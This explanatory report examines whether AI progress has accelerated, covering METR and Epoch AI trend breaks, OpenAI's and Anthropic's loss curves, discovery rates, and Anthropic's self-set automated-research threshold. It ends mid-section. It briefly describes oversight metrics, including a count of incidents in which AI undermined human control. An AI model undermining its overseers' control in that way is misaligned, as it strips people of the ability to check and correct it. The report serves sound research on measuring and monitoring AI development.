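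| Peak | Announced | Low point | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | July 1980 | July 1981 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | November 1982 | July 1983 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | March 1991 | December 1992 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 | July 2003 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | June 2009 | September 2010 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | April 2020 | July 2021 |

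The committee took about seven months on average to announce a peak and fifteen to announce a low point. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when it declared that they had begun, and the 2001 recession ended in the month of the announcement. The quickest declaration took four months. It followed the collapse at the start of the pandemic, which was so deep and widespread that the committee did not need to see how long it would last.

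The committee deliberately waits until there is no doubt and statisticians have made their routine revisions. It has not changed an announced date since its creation in 1978. This is a good policy for writing an official history, where errors do harm but delay does not. Central banks and governments cannot wait for the committee, because responding late does harm, so they use faster, less certain signs and accept that some will be false.

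### Warning signals before a tipping point

Everything so far concerns changes that have already happened, but ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is approaching a tipping point, so that people could act beforehand. Their main idea is that a system loses its ability to recover from small disturbances before it tips. A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and hardly returns at all when the bowl has almost become a slope.

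A simple model shows what this does to data. Let x be the distance from the normal state:

x this month = a × x last month + a random shock

When a is 0.5, half of any disturbance remains after one month. When a is 0.9, a disturbance takes between six and seven months to shrink by half. The number a is also the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one month's value and the next. As a approaches 1, each month looks more like the last, and the swings get larger because new shocks arrive before the system has recovered from old ones. With shocks of the same size, the variance at 0.9 is about four times the variance at 0.5. An observer can therefore look for slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance without knowing exactly where the tipping point is.

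Experiments support the idea. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported adding predatory fish to a Michigan lake over several years, until the food web switched from small fish to large ones. Compared with a nearby lake that they left alone, the lake showed warning signals more than a year before the switch was complete. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues found that laboratory yeast populations fluctuated more widely and more slowly as the researchers pushed them towards collapse. These results are persuasive because the researchers caused the change themselves and had something to compare it with.

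Historical evidence is harder to interpret. In 2008 Vasilis Dakos and colleagues examined eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past and found rising autocorrelation before all of them. But they had chosen those records because an abrupt change had occurred. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings argue that selecting cases this way can produce meaningless warning signals. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes switched state by chance. When they looked only at the runs in which a switch occurred, the usual statistics gave false alarms unusually often. A system generally needs several shocks in the same direction to escape a stable state by chance, and those shocks can look like a slow loss of stability.

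The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that the defendant is innocent. It is the same mistake to treat the share of tipping systems that showed a signal as the share of signals that precede tipping. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are approaching a tipping point, and 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the stable ones show rising autocorrelation. Then 235 systems will show the signal, but only 45 of them, or 19 percent, will be approaching a tipping point.

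Warning signals also miss some transitions. A large chance shock can push a system into a new state even though the system still recovers from small shocks as quickly as before. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings concede that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance. If the cause of a transition changes very quickly, the system may also pass the tipping point before there are enough observations to measure a slower recovery.

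Even when the theory applies, detecting the signals takes a lot of data. With 50 observations, an estimated autocorrelation has a typical error of about 0.1, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between two periods of that length could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's published loss figures cover 13 models, far fewer than 50.

A more basic difficulty with AI progress is that the theory describes a system that keeps returning to a stable state, but capability scores and training losses follow trends and have no normal level. Researchers could subtract the trend and study what remains, but a badly chosen trend line leaves long runs of values on the same side of it, which raise the autocorrelation even if the system hasn't changed. The method might suit parts of the problem that do have a normal state, such as how quickly a company restores human review after a period of heavy automation. For a change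 in the pace of AI development, observers mostly have a series whose trend may have changed, and they have to judge afterwards whether it did.

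## Has the pace of AI progress changed, and when was it noticed?

Several measures of AI capability began to rise about twice as fast during 2024, but good evidence of the change arrived only in early 2026. The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss changed in February 2026, and outsiders learned of it that November. This second change is more open to rival explanations because it depends on one company's figures, while the 2024 change appears in measures that cover many developers' models.

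### The 2024 break

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR released its first time horizons in March 2025, for models going back to 2019. Horizons had doubled about every seven months. METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but it had only six models from which to judge this.

Ten months later, METR (2026) repeated the exercise with a larger set of tasks, including more long ones, and estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

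| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Old tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| New tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |

Growth on the old tasks was already faster after 2023 than over the whole period. The further drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131 came mostly from changing the test, although METR had also measured a slightly different set of models. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rose from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes, though the model was the same. Comparing only the headline figures from March 2025 and January 2026 would therefore overstate the speed-up.

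#### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for the same break in four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's own capabilities index (ECI), an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a programming benchmark.

An index of this kind has to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to put models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming anything about how fast models improve. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula from educational testing:

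probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of being right, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers.

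Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a straight line that could bend. A third used two lines, one for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The remaining five got steadily steeper, and the most extreme rose to infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past scores well just because it is flexible, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's error in predicting later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Statisticians call this *expanding-window cross-validation*.

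Suppose a model index, measured every six months, stands at 100, 103, 106, 109, 116 and 123. A straight line fitted to the first four scores predicts 112 for the fifth, 4 points too low. Refitted to the first five, it predicts about 118 for the sixth, about 5 points too low. If the line can bend after the fourth score, it predicts the sixth exactly.

The main criterion was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and the conclusions held in all of them. It did this partly because developers had begun releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

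Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across these three, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that the best score reached so far has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

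These slopes help explain why the change took so long to recognise. Six months after a change from 6 points a year to 14, the new trend is only 4 points above the old one. That gap is smaller than the 5-point width of the 90 percent confidence interval for o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, which ran from 133 to 138. The initial jump made the break easier to see, but one high score could also have been an outlier.

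Some of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The data are good evidence that the pace rose, but much weaker evidence about whether it then stayed constant or kept rising. Forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on which it did.

The cause is also uncertain. Reasoning models arrived within a few months of two other changes, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used to answer questions, and Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of the three. The date is disputed too. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, writes that Epoch AI believes the faster trend began in early 2024. If that is right, the first public reasoning models came too late to have started it.

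#### The measure that did not bend

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best. One possible reason is that the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers' recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on work under such tight limits. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real break in the trend.

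The result does point to a limit on the other three measures, which mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a large scale. A computer can't check a contract negotiation or a judgment about a historical argument in the same way, and progress on such tasks may not have accelerated. Because the three measures test similar skills, their agreement is also weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between three independent measures would be.

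#### One industry trend or several company trends?

A frontier trend follows whichever company is ahead, so it can steepen when only one company speeds up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running set of notes on LessWrong, later included a breakdown of the ECI by company. It attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI, whose models improved fast enough to dominate the frontier for a while. Anthropic's scores show no speed-up that year, but they began rising about twice as fast in late 2025.

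On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. nostalgebraist asks why the two breaks should have different explanations, and suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. METR attributes most of Anthropic's continuing speed-up to AI automation. The scores for individual companies are sparse and noisy, so they show little more than a rough order of events.

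A total can start growing faster even when none of its parts does. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 90 and triples every year, while another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Todd found a similar pattern in the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, largely because fast-growing Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

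### The February 2026 break

Some observers suspected a new speed-up within months of the bend in OpenAI's loss, though they could not see the loss. Todd was one of them, writing soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates using Epoch AI's scale placed it on trend.

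Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether the pace had changed. Mythos was a single data point, Anthropic had been behind and might simply have caught up, and the model's price suggested it was about five times larger than the one before. Time horizons could not settle the question either, because Todd estimated one of about 40 hours for Mythos and the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours.

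This judgement was reasonable on the public evidence, but it was made without figures that only OpenAI had. The company published them in November. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, they showed that its models' loss had changed little between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.2 (late 2025). Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years had come from later stages of training. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell quickly.

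At the rates Cotra and Denain fitted, nine months on the new trend lower the loss by about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for three years on the old one. A change that large is unlikely to be noise, but it could have several causes, most of which do not involve AI speeding up its own development.

#### Two years of work arriving at once

The main objection to reading the bend as a lasting change of pace is that a backlog of research may have caused it, as gw suggests. gw cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who publicly described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend. gw estimates that five or six months separate it from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to follow Spud with a bigger run.

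gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The criticism is fair. The backlog explanation fits the timing and requires nothing unusual. It also makes a prediction, since a backlog runs out. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stored improvements and its spare computing power. A feedback loop would tend to keep the loss falling quickly.

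OpenAI's newest internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall in loss had not stopped by November. This is consistent with both a feedback loop and gw's account, which allows for several successive increases in scale.

#### Larger training runs

Pretraining loss usually falls as developers use more computing power, roughly according to this formula:

loss = E + A / C^α

C is the effective computing power, which rises when a developer uses more chips or uses them more efficiently. E is a floor that no model can get below, because some text is unpredictable. A and α are constants. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the fact that the floor is unknown among the difficulties that OpenAI's post acknowledges.

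For a model whose loss is 0.5 above the floor, the table shows how much effective computing power would have to grow in a year to produce each of the two fitted rates.

| Value of α | Loss falls by 0.022 | Loss falls by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.25-fold | 6.5-fold |

A 42-fold increase in one year would be extraordinary, unless a company had been saving up improvements. A 6.5-fold increase could come from one much larger training run and ordinary efficiency gains. The published figures do not include C, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

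Model size may explain part of the fall in loss. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. If the points lay on one smooth curve, larger training runs would explain the bend. A further drop at a given amount of computing power would mean that OpenAI's methods had improved, although it would not show whether people or AI systems had improved them.

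#### A fault in the ruler

OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the loss figures may not correct for this. If a passage has a total loss of 100, splitting it into 100 tokens gives an average loss of 1.00 per token, while splitting it into 95 longer tokens gives about 1.05, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. That difference is more than two years of progress on the old trend.

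If uncorrected, a change of this kind would make the models after GPT-4 look worse than they were, which would flatten the early part of the curve and exaggerate the sevenfold acceleration. It could not make the later part steep, because the switch happened two years too early.

The choice of test text could affect the later part. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, so a company that put more code into its training data would do better on this test without improving as much at predicting other text. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the ordinary decisions behind pretraining gains.

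Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of different years from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed text. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The balance may differ in very large models, which can make use of poorer data. But if data matters anywhere near as much at OpenAI, a change in the mix of training data could explain a good part of the bend.

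Loss can also change without any change in ability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI distorted its figures like this. A new training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, could accidentally have a similar but smaller effect.

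#### A dozen points

The two-line fit uses about a dozen models to estimate four quantities: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. The bend falls in roughly the last fifth of the series, where tests for breaks are least reliable. There are so few models after February 2026 that one or two unusual ones could change the second slope substantially. The claim that loss fell faster in 2026 is therefore much better supported than the estimated factor of seven.

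#### Anthropic's curve

Ajeya Cotra responded to OpenAI's figures by asking other companies to publish theirs, and Anthropic did so on 4 December. Kaplan set Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. The shapes could still help to separate the explanations, because a backlog at OpenAI should bend only OpenAI's curve, while a method or data source that spread through the industry should bend both. To compare the levels as well, the companies would have to test their models on the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could put together a suitable set of texts fairly easily.

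Even perfectly comparable losses would not capture gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster in 2024, when its loss barely moved, and its loss began to fall quickly in 2026. An observer who followed only one of these measures would have missed one of the accelerations.

### Have discoveries accelerated?

Benchmarks and losses measure how models perform in test conditions. If models have improved as much as the scores suggest, people should also be making more discoveries with them. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such an increase in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). They collected every public series of discoveries they could find, whether or not AI had contributed, and checked whether the slopes changed. They marked January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might become visible. AI agents gathered and analysed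 the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in computer security, where researchers reported new software vulnerabilities much faster than in 2025.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date given | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
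| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The last column is probably too low, since finders do not always mention AI. But the counts may also reflect more effort as well as better tools. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and fear of AI-assisted attacks may have led companies to spend more on ordinary searches.

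They also exaggerate the practical change, because serious vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by 10 percent. Attacks can come months or years after publication, so that gap may narrow.

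In mathematics, METR judged an acceleration likely but hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new papers in combinatorics in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to importance. AI had helped to solve three problems from such lists by August, but the lists are too short to show a rate of progress. The study's series for the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, was still flat in August, with six problems open. By late November an OpenAI model had solved one of those six, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, as gw mentions.

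The study found no clear acceleration in seven data series that track the speed or quality of algorithms. The series include the rating of the chess program Stockfish, which has risen about 50 points a year since 2013, and the speed of commercial software for planning and scheduling. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants have set records regularly since September 2025. AI is credited in only five of the improvements, and they account for a fairly small share of the progress since 2019.

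This finding puzzled Cunningham and Rush, because other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. The finding also concerns the part of the study closest to AI research, where faster algorithms make training cheaper. AI may be less useful for this work than for finding software bugs, or companies may be keeping their best algorithms to themselves. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier models, so results in public contests may lag behind what its own researchers can achieve.

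## Has AI sped up its own development past a set threshold?

By October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, and AI was probably the main reason. The company's safety policy treats roughly that situation as a threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on which earlier pace counts as normal and how much of the change AI caused, and judging this also requires evidence that the company has kept private.

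### How to measure automated research

Benchmark scores show what AI systems can do in tests, but not how much of a company's research they do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics to fill this gap. They fall roughly into four groups, each with its own weakness.

| Group | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Sample research tasks, randomised trials comparing people and AI | Most tests cover programming, and success may not carry over to real projects |
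| Actual use | Staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time | People misjudge how much AI helps them, and heavy use need not mean faster progress |
| Inputs | Number of researchers, use of computing power, capital share of spending | They also change for reasons unrelated to automation |
| Oversight | Reviews of errors that people missed, incidents in which AI undermined human control | They show how well people control the work, not how fast it goes |

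The capital share is the part of a company's research spending that goes on things like computing power instead of salaries. If it rises from 60 to 80 percent, AI agents may have taken over work from researchers, or the company may have bought more chips to train a larger model.

Chan and colleagues included oversight because automation can create more work to check while leaving fewer people who understand it. They recommend reading the metrics together. If a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions and also finds more defects in AI's work, the two together are more worrying than either change alone.

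### Why staff misjudge their own speed

Surveys are among the easiest of these measures to collect, but a trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took about 20 percent longer with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 120 and felt like 80, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5.

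AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown finding is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judged the new data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so their absence makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

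Researchers still have surveys, but the answers depend on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people and different work, but the contrast is a reason to treat the survey's later figures cautiously.

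Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little support for it, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

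Anthropic later reported a productivity gain of about fourfold from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, AI would be as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. The post calls this very unlikely.

#### Counting code

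Records of work don't depend on memory, but researchers must choose what to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies a large gain. If each line of code is as useful as before, standard economic models all suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if coding and other work matter equally, and output is the square root of their product, then eight times as much code with no change in other work gives about 2.8 times the output. But if much of the new code is padding and the useful part has only tripled, output is about 1.7 times what it was. Kwa noted that others at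 METR disagree with the conclusion.

By the third quarter, code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which draws on Anthropic's securities filing. The two baselines differ slightly, but research output is very unlikely to have grown fivefold in one quarter. Code volume is therefore good evidence that engineers have changed how they work, but it doesn't reliably measure how much research has sped up.

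### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Dramatic acceleration has two conditions:

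- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It has to compare the new rate both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

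The policy illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one and improve 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate, because research also depends on other inputs.

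The condition on pace is harder to meet than the condition on cause. The pace has to be twice the fastest earlier one, which is a high bar for a company that has already progressed quickly, while Anthropic only has to find it plausible that AI is a substantial cause. Anthropic also decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so there is no official crossing date until it announces one.

#### What follows from a crossing

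The most binding consequence of crossing the threshold is outside review. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and if Anthropic removes important information from a risk report it publishes on such a model, at least one independent reviewer has to see a nearly complete version. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask for public comments within 30 days. Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training models.

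Anthropic also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and run ambitious research projects on security. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. A further set of recommendations would require strong arguments that even a state could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

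One of Anthropic's commitments would require it to hold back development if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. This commitment is unlikely to apply soon because OpenAI and Google are releasing models close to Anthropic's.

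#### What Anthropic has said about crossing it

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

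In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, so almost four months passed before the public learned that the models might have crossed it.

That same week, Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It does not appear to have declared by early December that it had crossed the threshold. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027 and must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the threshold.

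### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

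Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them. This let METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline and compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
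|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Much of the wider range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks. A model that begins to solve the last few tasks on a benchmark has improved a great deal if those tasks are far harder than the rest, but only a little if they are slightly harder. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, even though 1.1 would mean almost no change and 2.9 would be far past the threshold.

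METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case its own trend exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive.

The estimated speed-up has risen with newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces it through three sources: at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model, and 1.9 in METR's assessment, which came about six weeks after the Opus documentation. Some specialists had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

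#### How much of the change is due to AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started adding training compute faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026.

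The interviews show why this could only be a guess. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

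METR saw more evidence on the causes than it could publish. It says it could describe some of the redacted evidence in general terms, but other redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Readers can check the 1.9-fold estimate against a public graph, but they have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. METR kept control of its conclusions, which makes that trust more reasonable. Its team was not unanimous about the overall estimate.

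### Has Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She reasoned that both of the policy's conditions were met, because METR found roughly double the earlier pace and thought AI was mostly responsible for sustaining it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

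Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers if this is right:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power for training and on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. In the policy's example, an 81-fold improvement with a threefold rise in computing power requires methods to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of work in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
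2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of help has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough figure for October is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain in informal polls on the company's messaging system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the polls counted emoji reactions and people are poor judges of their own speed. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, so it cannot prove this. It does show that the claim implies a tenfold gain in labour, so anyone who finds that absurd has reason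 to doubt either the doubling or AI's share of it.

#### A late version of the 2024 break

The main objection comes from nostalgebraist, who suggests that the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning caused both OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. AI could have done little to automate research in 2024, so if this is right, automation is not needed to explain either speed-up.

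Davidson accepts part of this argument. He thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. But he adds that people who doubt AI's contribution must then believe that a given amount of research now produces more progress than they had thought. That would also strengthen the feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research.

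Whether Anthropic's faster pace lasts will not settle the dispute on its own. The pace also stayed high after the 2024 break, so it could last under either explanation. A further acceleration with no new training method to explain it would favour automation. Both explanations could be partly right, since METR distinguishes the causes in late 2025 from those in October 2026. Reinforcement learning could have started the faster trend, and AI could since have kept it going as easy gains ran out. That is plausible, but METR's main evidence for it is not public.

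The objection also affects the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the new pace with the fastest the company has "observed" without much help from AI. If the baseline covers only Anthropic's own models, METR's figure of 1.9 applies. If it includes what OpenAI achieved after 2024, the threshold is higher, and the 1.4-fold estimate suggests that Anthropic may still be well short of it.

#### A jump or a steeper trend

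A single large improvement can also look like a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph, in which the recent trend rises by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. A one-off jump of 14 points, with the pace still at 15 points a year, would give the same total after a year.

Mowshowitz grants that a jump at Mythos, with the same trend before and after, could explain the scores of the released models alone. The newer internal models count against this explanation because their scores kept rising faster than the old trend. dprkay agrees that a jump cannot be the whole explanation, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well.

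The policy defines a doubled rate as two years' progress in one. A jump combined with a moderately steeper trend could meet that definition. After the jump, progress would continue at 1.63 times the old pace, and the case that the trend was leading to even greater acceleration would be weaker.

#### Weighing the case

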